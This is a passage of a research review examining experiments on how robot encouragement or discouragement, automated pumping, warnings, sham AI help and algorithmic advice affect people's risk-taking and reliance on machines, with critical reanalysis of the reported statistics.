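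### Discouragement from a robot

Advice to be careful has had a more consistent effect. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023), 113 adolescents played the balloon task alone or with an on-screen human or robot avatar that urged them to take either more risk or less. According to a summary in *Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025), discouragement from either kind of avatar reduced risk-taking compared with playing alone, while encouragement made no significant difference. Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues then found the same pattern with a robot in the room.

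Gummerum and colleagues tested 172 students with an average age of about 19. Of these, 51 played 30 balloons alone, 60 played beside a Pepper robot that encouraged them and 61 played beside one that discouraged them. The balloons followed the usual rule. Earnings became tickets in a raffle for twenty £10 vouchers.

Before the game, the program picked six balloons at random. When a player in the encouraging group tried to cash out on one of these, the robot said, "Are you sure? Why not try one more?" If the player kept pumping, the robot made another encouraging remark. On the other 24 balloons, it spoke only if the player tried to cash out before 50 pumps, choosing one of 13 encouraging sentences at random. The discouraging robot followed the same schedule with different lines, such as "I think you are risking too much."

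The researchers compared the groups with Poisson regression, this time corrected for the large differences between players. Poisson coefficients are differences between logarithms, so the coefficient of −0.47 for pumps means that the ratio between the groups is e^(−0.47), or about 0.63. That is 37% fewer pumps, whereas the researchers interpret the coefficient as making players ".47 times less likely to pump". The table converts the other results by the same calculation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

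| Result over 30 balloons | Discouraging robot, compared with no robot | Encouraging robot, compared with no robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 37% fewer (27% to 47% fewer) | 4% fewer (14% fewer to 8% more) |
| Bursts | 33% fewer (23% to 42% fewer) | 3% fewer (11% fewer to 7% more) |
| Points earned | 36% fewer (27% to 45% fewer) | 6% fewer (15% fewer to 3% more) |

The discouraging robot led students to take less risk and earn less money. In the balloon task, taking less risk improves earnings only for people who pump too much, and most people pump too little. Gummerum and colleagues present the result as a promising sign for programmes that aim to reduce gambling, dangerous driving or drug use, where less risk is usually the goal.

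The burst rule explains why earnings fell almost as much as pumping. If a player who plans 30 pumps cuts pumping by 37%, to about 18, average earnings drop from 23.0 points a balloon to 15.5. A player at this level bursts few balloons, so avoiding some of those bursts saves few points, while each pump given up would probably have earned points.

A dislike of risk cannot easily justify choosing 18 pumps over 30 either, because it would have to be extreme. Over 30 balloons, the 18-pump player averages 464 points, while the 30-pump player would still earn about 549 in a session two standard deviations below average.

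The effect of encouragement is less certain. Hanoch and colleagues reported that it increased pumping by 23%, but the confidence interval in the 2025 results excludes an increase of more than about 8%. The earlier reaction to bursts did not reappear either. The median ratio of pumps after a burst to pumps before it was 1.06 for students playing alone, 1.10 with encouragement and 1.00 with discouragement, with no significant difference between the groups.

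One possible reason for the conflict is that students in the solo group described themselves as more willing to take risks, averaging 4.07 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 3.52 in both robot groups. Gummerum and colleagues take this as a sign that random assignment had failed to balance the groups. If the solo group was naturally bolder, its pumping could have hidden a real effect of encouragement. But the students answered the question after the game, so the session may have influenced their answers. The 2021 experiment also asked the question after the game, and the solo group again had the highest average, so playing beside a robot may make people describe themselves as more cautious. Adjusting for the answers did not change the effect of discouragement on pumps, but this adjustment is not fully reliable because the robot may have influenced the answers.

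Students who called themselves bolder lost the most under discouragement. Among students who played alone, they earned more than the others, but this advantage disappeared among students who were discouraged.

### Social pressure, information or interruption

A remark such as "I think you are risking too much" could reduce pumping because players want to please the robot, because they think it knows something about the balloons, or merely because the remark interrupts them.

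Interruption alone cannot explain the 2025 results. The encouraging and discouraging robots followed the same schedule, yet players who heard discouragement pumped much less than players who heard encouragement, so the words must have mattered. Interruption is a more plausible explanation for the 2021 result, because being questioned at every early cash-out makes stopping more trouble than continuing to pump, and the silent robot never interrupted anyone. A robot that interrupted with a neutral remark would test this. The closest test so far is Ren and Belpaeme's neutral message, "Can you touch the box?", which raised the adjusted score by only two pumps over encouraging text alone, and that difference was not reliable.

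Players had good reason to treat the robot as a source of information, because it had just explained the game and nobody had told them the odds. A student who lowered their estimate of a safe balloon size after hearing a warning was making a sensible inference. Their own balloons would then have given them some reason to doubt the warning, since a player who always stops at 18 pumps sees about 26 of 30 balloons survive. But cautious players never see what happens at 40 or 60 pumps, so a false warning can go uncorrected. Telling all players the burst rule in advance would remove the robot's apparent advantage in knowledge. If they still pumped less when it discouraged them, the cause would have to be something other than information about the odds.

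Some evidence points to social pressure. In Gummerum and colleagues' discouraging group, students who thought better of the robot pumped less and burst fewer balloons, though they too gave their opinions after the game. In Ren and Belpaeme's experiment, players with more negative attitudes toward robots, measured before the game, had lower adjusted scores when the robot was there. The correlation was −0.34 with speech alone and −0.64 with brief touch, compared with a non-significant −0.19 in the game without a robot. After their first game with the robot, players rated it less reliable and less competent than before, but more benevolent. If they pumped more because they believed the robot understood the balloons, one would not expect them to rate it less competent afterward.

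Small stakes would also make it easier to go along with the robot. Twenty £10 vouchers shared among 172 students are worth an average of about £1.16 per student, so a student who earned 36% fewer raffle tickets gave up roughly 40 pence in expected winnings. In the 2021 experiment, someone who planned 30 pumps could expect to take home almost £7. The different payments might help explain why discouragement was so effective in 2025, though they do not explain why encouragement worked only in 2021. An experiment that varied the stakes but kept the same robot could show how much people obey it out of politeness.

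### Whether scripted remarks are recommendations

"Why not try one more?" proposes a definite next choice, so it counts as a crude recommendation. "I think you are risking too much" is closer to a judgment of how the person has been playing. Neither remark gives a number of pumps, so researchers cannot calculate a weight of advice, and neither depends on anything about the balloon except when the player tries to stop.

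The timing of the robot's remarks makes the discouraging ones especially odd. According to Gummerum and colleagues, on 24 of the 30 balloons the robot spoke only when a player tried to cash out before 50 pumps. It therefore warned cautious players that they were risking too much and said nothing to the boldest. Players who responded by stopping earlier would trigger more warnings. Since each warning came when the player was already trying to stop, it probably affected play on later balloons more than on the current one.

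Under the burst rule, one more pump is worth taking on average up to pump 64, so on those 24 balloons encouragement was always good advice and discouragement was always bad advice. The encouraging robot could push someone past 64 only on the six randomly chosen balloons. The students in the 2025 experiment therefore seem to have relied too little on good advice and too much on bad advice. But no student received a mixture of the two, so the experiment cannot show whether people can tell them apart. The researchers also did not ask students how likely they thought a burst was, so it is unclear whether the students followed the robot against their own information or had too little information to resist it.

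The stronger response to cautious advice fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which suggests that cautious advice is harder to defy than bold advice. The 2021 experiment fits the model less well because its students followed the robot's encouragement. But it had no discouraging robot, so it cannot show which kind of advice has more influence.

### Human peers and groups of virtual players

Human company also has mixed effects on players' risk-taking. Gummerum and colleagues cite an experiment in which people aged 18 to 24 took more risks in groups of three than alone, but Lorenz and Kray found that children and adolescents took fewer risks when they believed a peer was watching. Deciding with a partner may have a steadying effect. In *Individual and dyadic continuous risk-based decision making*, people took more risks after a run of losses, but pairs increased their risk-taking less than individuals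 did.

Other players' actions can matter as much as their advice. Daneshi and Brass (2025), in *Does the risk-taking behaviour of a group influence individual risk-taking behaviour?*, placed 97 online participants in a virtual room with five computer-generated characters. Participants inflated a balloon by holding down a key and released it to keep their points. For each of 160 balloons, zero, one, three or five characters inflated their own balloons at the same time. The characters gave no advice, but participants could see the characters' scores, when they stopped and when their balloons burst. On some trials the characters stopped early, after about 4.5 seconds on average, and on others they stopped after about six seconds, close to the best time to stop.

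Participants held on longer and scored more points as more characters joined in. They also burst fewer balloons when all five were playing, which is surprising because holding on longer should normally cause more bursts. Daneshi and Brass suggest that participants learned more about the odds by watching a larger group. However, trials with and without other players were mixed together, so anything participants learned about the odds from the group should also have helped them when they played alone.

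Another possibility is that the characters helped participants keep track of time, so they stopped at more regular times. More regular stopping would raise the average stopping time on balloons that survived, for the same reason that more even plans raise the adjusted pump score. It would also prevent some bursts if the danger rises steeply toward the end of a trial.

Participants also took more risk when the characters did, stopping later and bursting more balloons. Across all group sizes, however, their total scores did not differ reliably from their scores with the cautious characters, even though the bolder characters stopped at nearly the best time.

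A robot can also affect players by joining the game. In *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams*, people took more risks in an adapted balloon task when a Nao robot played as their teammate or rival than when they played alone. Those who competed against the robot burst fewer balloons and scored higher, while those who cooperated with it took more risks without a similar gain. A silent Pepper robot made almost no difference in 2021, so a robot may have to speak or take part before it changes how people play.

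## Experiments with automated pumping, warnings and imagined AI help

A machine can affect a player's choices without recommending any, by taking over the pumping, by flashing a warning, or by doing nothing while the player believes it is helping. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Yang Chen and Zhijun Zhang of Zhejiang University tested automated pumping and warnings in three balloon experiments. They explain their results by the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They think people take more risks when they feel in control, and that automation weakens this feeling.

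### When the computer does the pumping

In the simplest experiment, students played 60 balloons each, some by hand and some with automated pumping, in random order. They pressed a key for every pump when playing by hand, while with automation they pressed it once and the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds until they pressed the spacebar or the balloon burst. This was about as fast as people pump for themselves. Each pump earned 0.01 yuan, and the burst point could be anywhere from the 2nd to the 45th pump.

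Chen and Zhang analysed data from 55 students, who averaged 17.0 pumps on surviving balloons by hand and 14.8 with automation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the printed statistics, is about 1.1 to 3.2 pumps. If every burst point in the range was equally likely, the best plan was 22 or 23 pumps, so automation moved students further from it. The loss was small, since a steady plan of 17 pumps averages 10.8 points a balloon and one of 14.8 averages 10.2.

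The paper also reports fewer burst balloons with automation, an average of 19.6 (SD 74) compared with 24.0 (SD 83) without it. These figures cannot be right, because a count between 0 and 60 cannot have standard deviations that large. A student who always stopped at 17 pumps would burst only about 11 balloons in 30.

Automation also meant that the balloon kept growing while a player hesitated, instead of staying the same size as it does when pumped by hand. A player who wanted to stop at 17 pumps had to press the spacebar in time and might have pressed early to be safe. The gap of 2.2 pumps equals about two-thirds of a second of automatic pumping. Varying the stopping point from balloon to balloon would also lower the adjusted score, but a student aiming for 17 pumps on average would need a standard deviation of nearly eight pumps to lower it by 2.2.

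In the automatic version of the task in *Clinical Depression and Punishment Sensitivity on the BART*, players enter their number of pumps in advance, so they don't have to stop in time. Young and McCoy report that players of an automated version who did not know the best strategy averaged 33 pumps, compared with 28 in the original experiment, where players pumped by hand. The comparison is loose because the players were different people, but it suggests that automated pumping does not by itself make people cautious.

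### Who starts the balloon

Chen and Zhang next had the computer do all the pumping and changed only how each balloon started. Forty-three students each played 120 balloons, which burst between the 10th and the 64th pump. After each balloon, they rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the inflation.

| Automation of the start | What the student did | Average pumps on surviving balloons | Sense of agency |
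|---|---|---|---|
| High | Nothing; the balloon started by itself | 20.5 | 3.8 |
| Medium | Pressed a set key on cue | 21.2 | 4.1 |
| Low | Pressed a set key at any time | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| None | Pressed any key at any time | No reliable difference from the other conditions | 5.1 |

Agency fell steadily as automation increased, but the differences in pumping were small. The computer now pumped ten times a second, so the difference of 1.2 pumps between high and low automation amounted to 0.12 seconds. Students who had nothing to do before the balloon started could wait with a finger on the spacebar, while those who had just pressed another key had to reach for it. A delay of a tenth of a second could produce most of the difference in pumping without any change in willingness to take risks.

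The last step in the table, from low automation to none, also fits poorly with the agency account. Agency rose by 0.54 points, more than at any other step, but students did not pump reliably more.

### What players could learn from a warning

In the remaining balloon experiment, the computer again pumped ten times a second, and the word "warning" flashed in red above some of the balloons for a tenth of a second. Fifty-one students played 90 balloons each, which burst between the 20th and the 80th pump. Before each balloon, the screen showed how reliable the warning system would be. A warning appeared on 80% of balloons at high reliability, 50% at medium and 20% at low.

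| Chance of a warning | Average pumps on surviving balloons | Sense of agency | Best possible average earnings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37.4 | 3.9 | about 41 |
| 50% | 34.6 | 3.7 | about 36 |
| 20% | 32.5 | 3.5 | about 30 |

Students pumped more when the warnings were more reliable, and the number of bursts did not change significantly. Chen and Zhang interpret the extra pumps as greater risk-taking. But the warnings were very informative, and a player who used them well would also have pumped more.

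Each warning came at a random point between 45% and 55% of the balloon's capacity. If it came at pump w, the burst point B must satisfy

w/0.55 ≤ B ≤ w/0.45,

which puts the burst between about 1.8w and 2.2w. After a warning at pump 25, for example, the balloon will burst somewhere from pump 46 to pump 55. The player can safely continue to pump 45 and should then stop, because the next pump has roughly a 1 in 10 chance of destroying 45 points to gain one. A player who followed this rule would never burst a balloon after a warning and would average about 45 points on those balloons. Without any warnings, the best plan is 40 pumps, which averages 26 points. (These figures, like the last column of the table, assume that all burst points were equally likely.)

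The absence of a warning was informative too. Suppose a balloon has reached 35 pumps without one. If the system is 80% reliable, the next pump has a 1.2% chance of bursting the balloon, because there is a fair chance that the balloon is large and its warning is still to come. If the system is 20% reliable, the warning has probably failed, and the chance of bursting is 2.1%. Both figures are below the break-even chance of 2.8% at this point, so another pump is worth taking in either case, but a player has better reason to continue when the system is reliable.

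It is doubtful that students knew enough to reason this way. They had three practice balloons to learn how the warning worked, and it appeared on all three. The paper does not mention students being told that the warning came about halfway to the burst, and it does not reproduce the wording they read. They could have worked out the rule from experience, but only from balloons that burst after a warning. A rough version would be easy to learn because the pumping was steady, so a balloon that took two seconds to reach its warning would burst nearly two seconds later.

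The results suggest that students did learn something of the kind. They did not treat the warning as an order to stop, since stopping at once would have meant about 25 pumps on average and a lower score when warnings were common. They did not ignore it either. A player who ignored the warnings and raised a fixed plan from 32.5 to 37.4 pumps would burst about nine balloons in 30 instead of seven, and that difference should have been detectable with 51 students.

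Information alone does not fully explain the pattern either. For a player who stops at 30 pumps if no warning has come and otherwise continues to 1.8w, switching from the least to the most reliable system raises the adjusted score from about 31 to 33 and cuts bursts from about four in 30 to one. The students' scores rose more and their bursts stayed about the same, so they probably used some of the added safety to pump further. This was still sensible, because even their highest average was below the best stopping point for a balloon without a warning.

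An overreliant player, by contrast, would trust the system completely, never stop without a warning, and burst every balloon on which the system failed. With 80% reliability, this player would still average about 36 points, well above the 26 available to someone who ignored the warnings. The average would fall to about 23 points with 50% reliability and to nine with 20%.

Chen and Zhang draw on research that uses "reliance" more narrowly, to mean carrying on while a system is silent, and "compliance" to mean responding to its alarms. On this view, missed warnings mainly weaken reliance and false alarms mainly weaken compliance. Their system missed bursts but never gave a false alarm. They suggest this is why agency rose with reliability, when an earlier experiment that varied false alarms had found the opposite. Because they averaged the balloons with and without a warning, their results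 do not show whether students pumped further after a warning or while waiting for one.

### Testing the sense-of-agency account

Chen and Zhang tested their explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. When they varied the start of the balloon, each added level of automation was associated with 0.44 fewer pumps through lower agency. They found no reliable effect beyond that, a result they call complete mediation. In the warning experiment, each step up in reliability was associated with 0.55 more pumps through agency and 2.14 more through other routes. Even if these estimates are taken at face value, agency accounted for only about a fifth of the effect of warnings.

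The analysis cannot show that agency caused the pumping. The researchers varied automation and reliability, but they only measured agency, and did so after each balloon. A student who has just let a balloon grow large and stopped it in time may feel in control because of that success. The researchers also pooled the surviving balloons of all students as if each came from a different person. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are, and it could make a difference between people look like an effect of agency, for instance if bold students also tend to give high agency ratings.

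Comparing each student with themselves partly avoids the pooling problem. Students in the experiment on starting the balloon averaged 22.5 pumps on balloons where they reported high agency and 19.8 where they reported low agency. This doesn't show whether feeling in control leads to more pumping or more pumping leads to feeling in control.

Some of the printed statistics are also implausible. The paper gives the direct effect of automation as −0.001 with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.34, although the middle of that interval is 0.12. In the warning experiment, it gives an enormous effect size of 8.683 for the difference in pumping between high and low agency. This is evidently the standard deviation of the differences, printed in the wrong place, and the correct effect size is about 0.78. These errors do not overturn the main averages, but they are a reason to repeat the experiments.

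The idea that agency encourages risk has some support elsewhere. Ashby (2026), in *Sense of agency and decision making*, proposes that a stronger sense of agency activates more of the brain's dopamine neurons, which raises the subjective value of gains much more than losses. In Ashby's example, a person is indifferent to a coin toss that wins $79 or loses $48, because the two outcomes feel equally large, at +50 and −50. If greater agency changes these values to +69 and −53, the toss is worth 0.5 × 69 − 0.5 × 53 = +8, and the person accepts it. As evidence, Ashby cites two sets of balloon experiments in which people took more risks when the balloon grew immediately after a key press than when it grew half a second later. Ashby also cites Chen and Zhang's results, so the theory is not independent confirmation of them.

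One of those sets of experiments points to another explanation. In *Control Alters Risk-Taking*, Karsh, Haklay and colleagues (2021) compared a balloon task in which acting raised the risk of losing money with one in which acting lowered it. People acted more in both versions when their actions had an immediate effect, whether or not they had noticed the manipulation. Karsh and colleagues conclude that seeing an action work motivates people to act, and that a high score in the balloon task may partly reflect this motivation rather than a taste for risk.

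Their account fits automated pumping well. When people pump by hand, pumping is the action with a visible effect, but when pumping is automated, almost the only thing they can do is stop the balloon. An urge to act would therefore make people pump more by hand and stop automated pumping sooner. *Active involvement, not illusory control, increases risk taking in a gambling game* similarly reports that, among 100 people, physically handling the gambling device increased risk taking, but an illusion of control did not explain the increase. Letting participants choose their gamble strengthened the illusion but did not make them take more risks.

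An urge to act cannot explain the effect of the warnings, because students had the same keys to press at every level of reliability. Predictability is a better candidate. Imaizumi (2026), in *Sense of Agency and Risk-Taking*, found that delaying the outcome of an action made people feel more uncertain and take fewer risks without changing their sense of agency. Making outcomes more or less predictable changed uncertainty, risk-taking and sense of agency. Imaizumi suggests that perceived predictability may matter more than agency. A reliable warning makes a balloon more predictable whether or not the player feels in charge.

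### Belief in a machine that did nothing

People may also change their choices because they expect help they don't receive. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, using a modified version of the Columbia Card Task, a card-turning game. They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 27, after one withdrew consent and two had missing data. Each person wore a cap that recorded brain activity and played 20 rounds in each of two conditions, in varying order.

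In one condition, the researchers told participants that an AI was reading their brain waves and adjusting inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. In the other, they said the system was off. The system played no sound in either condition. To make the story convincing, the researchers cited real research, tested participants' hearing and had them wait two minutes while the system supposedly started.

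The researchers also changed the game so that sharper thinking would seem useful. At the start of each round, participants saw the 27 cards face up for a second before they turned over and shuffled too fast to follow. Participants believed that the system would help them keep track of the loss cards, but the program had fixed the outcomes in advance. In 13 of the 20 rounds the loss cards came last, and in the other seven the player was bound to lose.

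When the researchers revealed the deception, 14 participants said they had fully believed the story, 11 reported minor doubts and one had not believed it. Before playing, participants expected to score an average of 480 points with the system and 347 without it.

Being told that the system was on did not reliably change how many cards people turned over. They turned over about 0.8 more cards with its supposed help, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 fewer to 2.0 more. Villa and colleagues dismiss any difference as smaller than one card, but their estimate of 0.42 (interval −0.19 to 1.01) is half of the actual difference because they coded the two conditions as 1 and −1. Their results for the number of loss cards confirm this, since the estimate is 3.9 while the averages differ by 8.1 cards.

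The finding in the paper's title comes from differences between people. Those who expected the largest gain from the system turned over more cards when they thought it was on. This is weaker evidence than an effect of the description itself would be, because the researchers did not assign anyone's expectations. People eager to go along with the experiment might have both forecast a large gain and played more boldly. Adding expectations to the statistical model did not improve its predictions, and the effect could easily look different in a larger sample.

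In the brain recordings, participants with the supposed help showed a weaker P300, an electrical response that peaks about 0.3 seconds after an event, when they turned over a loss card. Villa and colleagues think losses may have felt less personally relevant to these participants.

The claim that people still believed in the system after using it is also open to question. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that they did better with it was 4.8 before playing and 4.4 afterwards. The researchers treated 3 as neutral and compared both ratings with it, but the middle of the scale is 4. Compared with 4, only the rating before playing is clearly positive.

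The paper reports no reliable overall increase in risk-taking, and it describes seven rigged losses in every 20 rounds. But according to a press account from HIIT, the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, most participants thought the system had helped them, this made them take greater risks, and they almost never met a loss card.

Related experiments support the placebo effect more than its link with risk. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles after hearing that an AI would adapt the difficulty to their errors or their bodily responses. The difficulty was random, but the sham description changed how well people thought they would do. Villa and colleagues built on that design. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) found that the effect persists even when people hear negative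 descriptions of the AI. Neither study replicated the card-task result, which still depends on 27 people.

### Less risk with automation, more with expected help

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the card task, participants turned over every card by hand in both conditions, and only their belief about the machine changed. If the system had really helped them track the loss cards, turning over more cards would have been sensible. Automated pumping offered no such advantage because it did not change the odds. It removed the repeated key presses and forced players to stop a moving balloon in time.

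Both the warnings and the sham AI gave players a reason to think they could avoid a loss, but only the warnings really helped. Students who pumped further with a reliable warning system were using good information, while participants who turned over more cards because of a silent brain cap were relying on help that did not exist.

Extra risk also affects earnings differently in the two games. In the balloon task, taking more risk usually raises earnings. In the card task, if the shuffle is fair and the player can't track the cards, a player should turn over 18 of the 27 cards in the most favourable combination of prizes and penalties, and no more than one in any other. Excluding the rounds rigged to lose, participants averaged 23 cards with one loss card in the deck and 14 with three. In a fair game, players who already turn over this many cards would earn less if false confidence in a machine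 led them to turn over more. In the rigged game, the loss cards came last in most rounds, so turning over many cards usually brought no penalty.

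## Experiments with AI advice on bets and repeated choices

In experiments where people risk money after a machine recommends a choice, they have both ignored good advice and followed bad advice against their own judgment. Which mistake they make seems to depend largely on how good the advice is and whether they can find that out. None of these experiments uses a balloon task. The closest is a version of the bomb task in which players could consult a chatbot.

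### Advice to bet and advice to pass

In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2022) asked people to decide whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games. Their pay depended on how well they did. One group received recommendations from a highly reliable AI, another from a less reliable one, and a control group had no AI. Like a pump in the balloon task, a bet puts money at risk, but the danger does not build up from one bet to the next.

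The researchers use "compliance" to mean following advice to bet and "reliance" to mean following advice to pass. Elsewhere in this report, "reliance" covers both.

The recommendations made people's bets more accurate but hardly changed how willing they were to take risks. With the highly reliable AI, people became better at telling winning games from losing ones. They passed more often when the AI advised passing, but did not bet more often when it advised betting. Elder and colleagues also conclude that people underrelied on the recommendations, giving them less weight than they deserved.

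Advice to pass was worth more because the payoffs encouraged betting. If, for example, a winning bet earns $2 and a losing one costs $1, betting is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning exceeds one in three, so a sensible person bets on most games. Advice to pass is therefore much more likely to change that person's choice than advice to bet. In the balloon task, advice to continue should be worth more, because most players stop too early.

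The experiment also tested whether people match probabilities, which means following advice about as often as it is right. If advice is right 80% of the time, someone with no other information who always follows it will be right 80% of the time. Following it on a random 80% of occasions and doing the opposite on the rest lowers that to 68%. People's behaviour fitted probability matching only when the less reliable AI advised them to bet.

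### Following a machine against the evidence

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much, even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often left the people who followed the advice worse off, and it also harmed others.

*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck and colleagues, 2023) had set out the team's design a year earlier. Players meet a new partner in every round of the game. An investor either keeps a sum of money or hands all of it to the partner, in which case it triples. The partner then keeps everything or returns half. In one round, some investors receive advice based on the partner's past decisions, and they believe it comes from either an expert or a language model. A control group receives no advice.

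If the sum is €10, investing it brings back €15 from an honest partner and nothing from a dishonest one. Investing therefore pays on average only if the chance of an honest partner is above two-thirds. In this game, bad advice can also hurt someone who never saw it. An investor who wrongly distrusts an honest partner gives up €5, but the partner loses €15. An investor who wrongly trusts a dishonest partner loses €10, and the partner gains €30.

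Nobody can know in advance what a partner will do, so the researchers could not mark advice as wrong. They planned to treat advice as counterintuitive if it went against what the investor expected or what most players in the control group did with the same history. Following such advice can be reasonable, since an investor might think the AI has spotted a pattern. But investors received advice only once, so they had no track record to justify trusting it over their own judgment.

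Repeated advice may weaken the effect of the AI label. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested 71 people, nearly all of them young women, on a simplified version of the game. Each person made 32 choices with advice, half of it supposedly from ChatGPT and half from another participant, and they followed both advisers about equally often. The sample was smaller than the planned 104, and the human adviser was an ordinary participant, so the thesis does not overturn the earlier result. It is still a reason to doubt that an AI label always makes people more likely to follow advice.

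### Why both results can be right

Suppose someone adopts the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of its quality. They will be right in half of those disagreements whether the AI is right in 80% of them or only 20%. This is underreliance in the first case, because they should have followed the AI more, and overreliance in the second, because they should have followed it less.

The differences between the two experiments fit this explanation. In Elder and colleagues' experiment, people could gain by following the reliable AI more. Klingbeil and colleagues looked at advice that went against the evidence, where the likely mistake was following it at all. They also compared advice labeled as coming from an AI with advice labeled as coming from a human, and people can prefer AI advice to human advice while still giving good AI advice too little weight.

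In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people read transcripts from a game show and decide who was telling the truth, with advice from AI of varying quality. When people had a poor adviser and weren't told its quality, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their performance recovered when the researchers revealed how good the AI was. A high-quality adviser helped either way. The researchers attribute part of the problem to people's expectations of what AI can do.

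Factors other than the quality of the advice also matter. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) gave people an AI helper for a complicated choice and found that some trusted it too much and did worse as a result, especially those who saw the choice described in terms of losses. A balloon player who thinks mainly about losing the temporary bank might also trust an AI too much, though nobody seems to have tested this.

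It is therefore hard to say whether people generally rely on machines too much or too little. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) treats trust as a matter of calibration, which means fitting reliance to what the AI can do. To calibrate their trust over a series of choices, people have to learn from the results, which are noisy when the choices are risky.

### Judging an adviser by its record

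In the balloon task, a short record can make the worse adviser look better. Advice to pump 64 times is the best available, but half of the balloons burst before then. Over eight balloons, the chance that six or more survive is only 14%. The chance is 88% with advice to pump 20 times, which earns about half as much on average. A player who judges the advisers by how often the balloon bursts will usually choose the worse one. Comparing total points instead would favour the better adviser about nine times out of ten.

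Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, studied how people read records of past successes and failures. They recruited 900 people and analysed 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each person saw 24 records of eight outcomes and said whether they would count on the ninth being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but some people learned that they came from an AI predicting share prices, others from a human forecaster and others from dice.

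People counted on a success more often after a mostly successful record than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 61 percentage points for the human, 56 for the AI and 30 for the dice. The gap between human and AI was statistically reliable in only one of the two analyses. When the successes came late in the record, people expected the dice to fail next, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. They made this error much less with the AI or the human.

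People's weak response to the dice was a mistake. A roll succeeded if it beat a fixed but unknown threshold, so past rolls gave information about the threshold. If all thresholds from one to six were equally likely, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance of success on the ninth. Forecasting whether a randomly chosen share will rise tomorrow, however, is probably close to guessing, so eight forecasts reveal little about skill. People seem to have inferred too much from the forecasters' results, whether the forecaster was human or machine.

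The researchers also tested how feedback affects which adviser people choose. They told people how many of their own 24 judgments had been correct, and arranged for some to get good feedback and others bad. People then chose either an AI or a human as the source of one more record.

| Earlier source | Chose the same source after good feedback | Chose the same source after bad feedback |
|---|---|---|
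| AI | 65% | 47% |
| Human | 25% | 12% |

Good feedback roughly doubled the odds of staying with either source. Some earlier experiments found *algorithm aversion*, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans. Herold and colleagues found no sign that people punished the AI more than the human. But the feedback was about the participants' own judgments, so the experiment is a weak test of how people react when a machine's advice costs them money.

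### Steady advice and exploratory advice

Advice can also look bad because it keeps changing. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, studied a task in which people earned points by opening one of ten boxes on each of 70 turns. Each box had its own average payoff, which people could learn only by opening it. They had to balance exploring new boxes against exploiting the best one they had found. Balloon players face a similar problem, since they learn little about large balloons unless they risk pumping one.

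Of the 600 people who finished, the researchers analysed 587. Everyone first played without advice. Then a control group continued alone, while the others saw a yellow square around the box that an algorithm recommended. The algorithm gave each box a score:

score = estimated average payoff + φ × uncertainty about that average.

A higher φ gives more weight to uncertainty, so the algorithm is more likely to recommend untried boxes. Every box starts with an estimate of 50 points and an uncertainty of 10. If a box yields 65 points on its first opening, its estimate rises to 57.5 and its uncertainty falls to about 7. With φ at 0.4, this box scores about 60 and an untried one 54, so the algorithm recommends the same box again. With φ at 3.3, it scores about 81 and an untried one 83, so the algorithm recommends an untried box.

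| Advice in the second half | Average points per choice | Choices matching the advice, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | – |
| Exploitative (φ = 0.4) | 60.4 | 57 |
| Balanced (φ = 1.4) | 60.8 | 54 |
| Explorative (φ = 3.3) | 60.0 | 35 |

People earned reliably more with advice from the exploitative or balanced algorithm than without advice. The gain from the explorative algorithm was smaller and not statistically significant. Yet in simulations, the exploitative and explorative algorithms both scored about 61 points when playing alone. Bao and colleagues suggest that people take consistency as a sign of expertise and mistake exploration for randomness or incompetence.

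Counting matching choices exaggerates the difference, because an exploitative algorithm often recommends the box a person would have chosen anyway. The researchers therefore estimated each person's habits from the first half and calculated how much a recommendation added to the appeal of a box. Again, people were most influenced by algorithms that explored less than they did. They were no more willing to follow an algorithm with habits similar to their own.

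Some of the resistance was sensible. The algorithm's score doesn't account for how many choices remain, but information about a new box is less useful near the end and useless on the last choice. A person who rejected advice to explore late in the task may have made a better choice than the one the algorithm recommended.

When people refused the advice, the untried boxes stayed uncertain, so the explorative algorithm kept recommending them. Its suggestions then looked even more erratic, which probably made people less willing to follow them. The same could happen with a balloon recommender that learns from the player's own balloons. If the player always stops at 20 pumps, the software gets no data on what happens at 50, and it may keep recommending large balloons that the player keeps refusing.

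### Blaming the wrong decision

When a result arrives only after many decisions, people must also work out which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval computer game. Players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another how many to use for attack. Players saw their final score at the end. The analysis covers 26 people, who played six games each and earned $15 to $25 depending on performance.

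Neither AI gave ideal advice. The defensive AI tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, although players scored better when they sent them later and gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less. After a bad game, however, players often delayed their attack and left their defence mostly unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the plan and so corrected the less important advice. After heavy losses, players also shifted toward more defensive strategies overall.

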